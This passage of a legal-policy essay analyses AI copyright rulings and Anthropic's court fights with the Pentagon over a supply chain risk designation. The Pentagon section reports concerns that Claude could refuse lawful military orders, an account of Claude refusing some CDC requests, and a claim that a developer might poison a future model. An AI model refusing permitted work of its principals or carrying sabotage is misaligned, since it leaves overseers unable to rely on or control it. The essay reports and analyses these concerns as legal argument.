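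The settlement is some evidence against the claim that paying authors would make the country lose its lead. Less than a year later, Anthropic released models so capable that the government ordered it to cut off foreigners' access. This evidence is limited because Anthropic was paying for past piracy and did not buy a license to train on those books in the future. A license covering all the text a model needs might cost far more.

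In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but only because they had presented almost no evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He agreed that training was highly transformative but, unlike Alsup, thought market dilution could defeat fair use. He expected that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". The Justice Department dismissed this part of the opinion as a mistaken aside, noting that the authors had barely argued the point.

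Meta had told Chhabria that a ruling against it would badly harm the public interest. He called the suggestion that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous", because a company that loses on fair use can still pay for permission. He added that AI companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, and that if they needed books as badly as they said, they would find a way to compensate the authors.

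Chhabria had no evidence about the cost of licensing millions of works, and some owners would be hard to find or might refuse. His answer also assumes that the companies' rivals abroad pay too, or that the cost is too small to matter. Still, he rejected an argument similar to the race argument in a ruling for a developer, though he did not need to.

### ROSS takes the argument to an appeals court

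*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the first AI training case that a federal appeals court has decided. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, hired a contractor to turn thousands of headnotes into questions with sample answers, and used these to train a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from real opinions. ROSS closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, but kept fighting it.

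In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that the copying was not fair use. He had decided in 2023 to leave the question to a jury, but reversed that decision, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. He found that the first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters and that the less important second and third favored ROSS. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that he weighed the possible public benefit of ROSS's tool against the harm to Westlaw's market. The public could already read the opinions without ROSS copying anyone's summaries.

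ROSS raised national security on appeal in a letter to the Third Circuit on March 12, 2026. The letter concerned filings Anthropic had made three days earlier in its dispute with the Pentagon. ROSS argued that the government "heavily relies on AI models", which need training data, and that fair use in AI training was therefore "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)).

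Nobody mentioned national security when three judges heard the case on June 11, according to the Third Circuit's transcript, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026). ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, began by saying that the case called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution". The judges kept asking how ROSS's product differed from Westlaw, and Davies conceded that, for a lawyer looking for a case, the two were at some level the same. He later argued that startups had little time and had to raise money and move fast. Judge Emil Bove answered, "That sounds very commercial and you're talking about public policy." Davies replied that America owed its position in AI to the energy of its startups.

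The government stayed out of the appeal while the parties were preparing it. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a list of the case's filings on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, includes 22 outside briefs, ten for ROSS and twelve for Thomson Reuters, but none from the United States. ROSS later pointed the appeals court to the Justice Department's September statement backing OpenAI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defense (Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

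On September 29 the panel ruled against ROSS anyway. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the dispute appeared to concern the future of AI legal technology but was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor with much the same purpose.

The table compares the court's findings with what the Justice Department argued for OpenAI four weeks earlier. The findings on the individual factors come from *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the ruling.

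| Factor | Third Circuit on ROSS | Justice Department on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use: "minimally transformative, at best" | For: exceedingly transformative |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for: published and largely factual | Probably for |
| Amount copied | Against: more than ROSS needed | Probably for: training shows the public nothing |
| Market effect | Against: a substitute for Westlaw | Strongly for: no substitute, and large public benefits |

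The appeals court was harder on ROSS than Bibas had been, because it also counted the amount copied against the company. Brinsa reports that ROSS had argued a loss would stall AI development, but the argument did not change the result. The court also asked what the trained product was for and refused to treat training as a purpose of its own, which is nearly the opposite of the department's advice to look at training separately.

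This is the best evidence so far against the third premise. A developer made the national security argument to a federal appeals court, pointed to the government's support for another developer, and lost. But the case was easy in one respect, because ROSS was defunct and its product found court opinions, so a judge could rule against it without fearing for the country's defense. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a case about generative AI, meaning models that write new text, though copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in such cases soon (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

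The ruling may not be final. In October ROSS said it would seek rehearing en banc and asked for until November 3 to file its petition (PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026)). It later told the full court that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

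### The OpenAI case

The New York lawsuits are a much harder test because OpenAI is one of the country's leading developers and the government has taken its side. Microsoft asked for a judgment of fair use three days after the government's filing (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). At the end of October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs, ending with the government's. The judge, Sidney Stein, had not ruled as of November 2 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

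Stein has many ways to rule for OpenAI without considering foreign rivals. Library associations, law professors and the American Council of the Blind also filed in support of fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief for neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks the training was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. Such a split decision would resemble *Bartz*. Third Circuit precedents, which apply in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, do not bind Stein.

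If OpenAI loses on fair use, the race argument will probably become more important, because the possible damages are so large. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Under the Copyright Act, owners who choose a fixed award over proving their losses can ordinarily get at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 10.8 million works, the total would be between $8.1 billion and $1.62 trillion. The low end is more than five times what Anthropic agreed to pay. The total would be much lower if many of the articles lack a timely registration, or if the court treats a whole newspaper issue as one work.

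The department has already prepared for that stage by arguing in a footnote that a few outputs reproducing articles could not justify a remedy that "cuts off or threatens massive liability" for language models in general. Publishers seeking an injunction would also have to show that it would not harm the public interest, as patent owners have had to do since *eBay*. That test would plainly allow OpenAI to present its warnings about China.

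### How to recognize a ruling that depended on the race

No outcome so far seems to have depended on the race argument. Alsup and Chhabria ruled for developers on ordinary copyright grounds before the government had filed anything, and Chhabria ridiculed the claim that a loss would stop the technology. Bibas and the Third Circuit ruled against a developer, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle. Companies and officials had been talking about the race since early 2025, and this may have influenced Alsup or Chhabria in ways their opinions do not show. But each left the developer exposed on an important point, Alsup on piracy and Chhabria on market dilution, and a judge trying to protect the industry would be unlikely to do that.

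A future opinion could mention China without bending the law. Judges often open with a paragraph on the importance of a new technology. A judge might also cite the government's statement for its reading of *Google v. Oracle*, just as they would cite a good brief from a law professor.

The clearest sign that a court had bent copyright law under this pressure would be a sentence that made the result depend on the national interest, such as this invented one: "The publishers have proved substantial harm to their market, but the nation's need to keep its lead in artificial intelligence outweighs it." The judge would be admitting that the publishers might have won against a company in another industry. A finding that licensing would let foreign rivals overtake American developers would be almost as strong a sign if the judge cited only the government's filing, which contains no evidence on the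 point. That would be fact deference, although the government is not a party to the case.

A judge who never mentioned China could still reveal the influence of strategic concerns by treating similar defendants differently. If the New York court excused OpenAI for copying whole articles but later held a maker of recipe apps liable for training a similar model in the same way, the most likely explanation would be OpenAI's greater strategic importance. Strategic concerns could also affect remedies. If Stein found infringement but refused an injunction because of national security, the publishers could still collect damages, as Krupp could when the Supreme Court let the army keep making Krupp's guns. If the court also limited damages to the minimum for that reason, OpenAI would get most of what it wanted from fair use, even though the ruling would be recorded as a win for copyright owners.

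## Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

The government is not a party to the copyright suits and has only given its opinion on them. It is the defendant in two suits that Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026, in which the judges had to decide whether to accept the Pentagon's account of a military danger. Both suits came out of the same contract dispute. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, and in September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon. The two cases are close to a natural experiment on how judges treat a security argument about AI, except that the courts applied different statutes.

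### Two restrictions and a deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down, and the two sides agree on most of the facts.

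In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use a weapon lawfully. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have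 a veto over the department.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. That designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it excludes the product from those systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he described as a way to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

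The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post where he called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he made the designation formal under two laws that Congress passed in 2010 and 2018.

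| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | the same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | national security systems | a wider range of information technology |
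| Warning to the supplier | none required | notice and a chance to reply first, unless there is an urgent security need |
| Milder measures | officials must find that none is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | officials must find that none is reasonably available |
| Where the supplier can sue | federal trial court | only the D.C. Circuit |

### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

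In San Francisco, Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2010 law, the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction on March 26, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by any lawful means. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything at summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when no important fact is in dispute.

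Lin found that the evidence behind the designation was thin. It consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael finished on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government never contradicted, that once a model is running on military systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it. The government then dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded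 that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was a lack of "trust" in the company.

Officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage either. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for companies essential to the country. The day after it, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

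The government cited the continuing talks as proof that it was not punishing anyone for speaking out. It also told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. That fear weakens another argument it could have made, that a contract would remove the danger, because no contract term would stop a supplier willing to make such changes.

On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. Government lawyers replied that a quiet refusal would have led to the same designation. Lin did not believe this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years.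 In that time the Pentagon had praised Claude and cleared the company for top secret work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

This part of her ruling is the most open to challenge. In his ultimatum, Hegseth tied the designation to Anthropic's answer on the contract term and did not ask the company to stay silent. A judge could reasonably have found the motive uncertain and held a trial.

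Lin also held that the government had to warn Anthropic and hear its side before acting. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's decision nine days earlier that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, reply before listing it. Given a warning, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about what the company can do to a deployed model.

The judge read "adversary" and the words around it in the 2010 law as covering hidden attacks such as malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, as required. The government conceded that no statute authorized his order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department had already told the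 court that contractors could keep using Claude on work for other customers.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, finding that it had not shown under *Youngstown* that the President lacked the power to order agencies to stop using its products. On everything else, she wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". She set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction.

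### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

The 2018 law requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to contest that designation separately. It asked for a stay, an order suspending the designation until the court ruled. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not try to answer them, deciding only which side would suffer more. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, though they noted Amodei's statement that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers. They weighed this "relatively contained" financial risk against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active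 military conflict". American forces were then using AI tools to fight Iran, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The order is good evidence for the erosion argument's second premise, that judges defer more to the government in emergencies. The judges named the war as a reason for denying the stay, and they might well have granted it if there had been no war. But the order is not an example of bending the law, because the test for a stay, like the test for a preliminary injunction, includes the public interest.

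The judges' account of the harm is easier to question. They wrote that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it did not want. But a stay would have suspended only the designation, and the Pentagon could still have ended its own contracts. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon passed over ordinary procurement channels in favor of a rarely used statute. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months while other contractors could not use it on Pentagon work. Anthropic stressed this contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

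### What the Pentagon could fear without a saboteur

The government's strongest argument is that Claude could refuse an order in battle even if Anthropic acted in good faith. Ordinary military software does what its operator tells it to, but Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and to refuse some requests. Testers can try only a sample of situations, so nobody can list every order that might trigger a refusal. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency. A similar refusal in battle could lead to deaths, and officers might not discover the problem until it happened.

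Contract limits add another uncertainty, because somebody has to interpret them under pressure. Michael stated under oath that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to another supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but a commander could still wonder whether it would object next time.

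The government also argued that ending its own contracts would not be enough, since other companies could build Claude into the products they sell to the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, faulted Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a company that wants to stay in the military's supply chain on its own conditions.

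Anthropic answered each point. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On the military version, the two restrictions were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Any AI model can behave unpredictably, including those of competitors that accepted the Pentagon's terms. These points might be a reason not to buy Claude, but Congress already lets agencies choose what they buy. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer wrote the only outside brief for the government.

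At the May hearing, Henderson said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth.

### What counts as manipulation

On September 25 the judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in an opinion also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote it and Rao joined. They found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 law.

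The disagreement is over what "manipulate" means. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas relied on three facts: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. None of this involves secrecy or malice, so on the majority's reading a supplier can "manipulate" its product by openly designing it to refuse some requests.

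That reading also explains why the technical evidence that helped Anthropic in San Francisco counted for less in Washington. Lin considered whether the company could interfere with a model after delivery, and it could not. But a refusal trained into Claude before delivery needs no later interference. Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

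Critics think the majority read the word too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while the record of what members of Congress said points to different threats. He concedes that such records do not settle what a law means. A more traditional argument uses only the text. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which all suggest hostile acts. The counterargument is that Congress wrote "maliciously" next to only one item, and that "any person" is plainly broader than "adversary" in the 2010 law.

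Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Her remark in May suggests that she, like Lin, would require something closer to sabotage.

The majority also found that Anthropic was treated fairly, because the Pentagon promptly told it of the exclusion and the reasons, then let it object. This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which another panel of the same court had decided five weeks earlier and which Anthropic had pointed out to the judges. The 2018 law does let officials act first when a security interest is urgent, but the Pentagon claimed urgency while allowing up to 180 days for the phase-out. The long phase-out does not prove that officials were pretending, since replacing software safely takes time even when the danger is real, but it suggests that they could have given Anthropic a few days to reply.

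On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum fits this finding. But the speech Lin had identified as the target was Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute.

### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | designation under the 2010 law, President's ban, order to contractors | exclusion under the 2018 law |
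| What counts as a risk | hidden sabotage by an adversary | manipulation by anyone, including open limits on a product |
| The evidence | four pages, partly withdrawn, and probably a pretext | "ample support" |
| Hearing for Anthropic | due before the decision | a later opportunity was enough |
| The government's motive | to punish public criticism | to get a contract term it needed |
| Remedy | designation set aside, permanent injunction | none |

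The two results are compatible. Under them, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use Claude and contractors may use it for other customers. The Justice Department had already conceded roughly these limits in court. Much of what Lin struck down was a punishment that reached far beyond military systems, and the D.C. Circuit never approved it.

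Differences in the statutes' wording could explain the whole disagreement about what a supply chain risk is. Lin relied heavily on the word "adversary", which does not appear in the later law's definition. If she had applied that law, she would have had to decide whether open restrictions count as manipulation, and she might have agreed with Katsas.

The statutes explain much less of the courts' disagreement over the Constitution. Congress cannot authorize officials to retaliate against a critic, so the question of motive was the same in both courts. The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed a ban on the whole company, which the contract dispute alone could hardly justify, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion that followed more naturally from a refused contract term.

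The 2–1 vote is the best evidence that the judges' own views mattered, because Henderson disagreed with her colleagues on the same statute and record. Those views may not have been about national security. Katsas and Rao are both Trump appointees, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. President George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson, and President Biden appointed Lin. There are too few judges to tell whether the split reflects deference on security, sympathy for a particular administration, or an honest disagreement about one word.

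Each court also considered the other's concern. Lin wrote that courts owe the government deference on security but found that even "maximum deference" could not save the designation. The D.C. Circuit had ordered both parties to explain how Anthropic could affect its models, which is more than the Supreme Court asked of the army in *Korematsu*. The majority then relied partly on facts that Anthropic admitted. It deferred most when it moved from finding the product uncertain to treating it as a security threat. According to the Clearinghouse, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

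A later case about an ordinary product would show whether the majority bent the law. Suppose an accounting program blocks customers from deleting old records, and its maker refuses to remove the block for the Agriculture Department. On the majority's reading, the maker is a person who may "manipulate" the program's function, and the department could seek to exclude the maker. If the D.C. Circuit accepted that result, it would be reading the statute broadly for everyone. If it rejected the result, the most likely explanation would be that the majority had read "manipulate" broadly in September because the product was military AI. The trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the broad reading leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

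### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Three reversals are a modest basis for a forecast without a count of the similar rulings the court left in place. Still, the conflict with *Hesai* gives the judges an ordinary reason to rehear the case, because full courts often do so to keep their precedents consistent.

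The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's September decision gives the government a useful precedent on motive and fair treatment, though it does not bind the Ninth Circuit and concerns a different statute. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin on retaliation while the September decision stood, two appeals courts would disagree about why the government acted, and the Supreme Court might take the case.

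### Security against a developer's own limits

The erosion argument's fourth premise is that the government will use its extra discretion to loosen the rules. Here, as with the export order three months later, it used that discretion against an American developer. The competitiveness argument favored Anthropic. In the Associated Press's *Appeals Court Rebuffs Anthropic in Latest Round of AI Battle*, the head of CCIA complained that the April order created uncertainty while American companies were competing to lead in AI. The judges put the military's immediate needs ahead of the health of a leading AI company.

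Taken literally, then, the premise is not supported by this case. But people worry about erosion because they fear AI will become less safe, and the case is less reassuring about that. No law required Anthropic's two restrictions. The company had chosen them as safety limits, and the Pentagon treated them as a danger. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A developer that wants military contracts now has a strong reason not to raise them, even if no court strikes down a safety rule.

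The same reasoning could eventually affect legislation. If a state required developers to build certain refusals into their most capable models, a developer that complied would be selling a product that may decline an order, which the D.C. Circuit majority accepted as a supply chain risk. The law would remain valid, but the Pentagon could exclude every company that complied with it.
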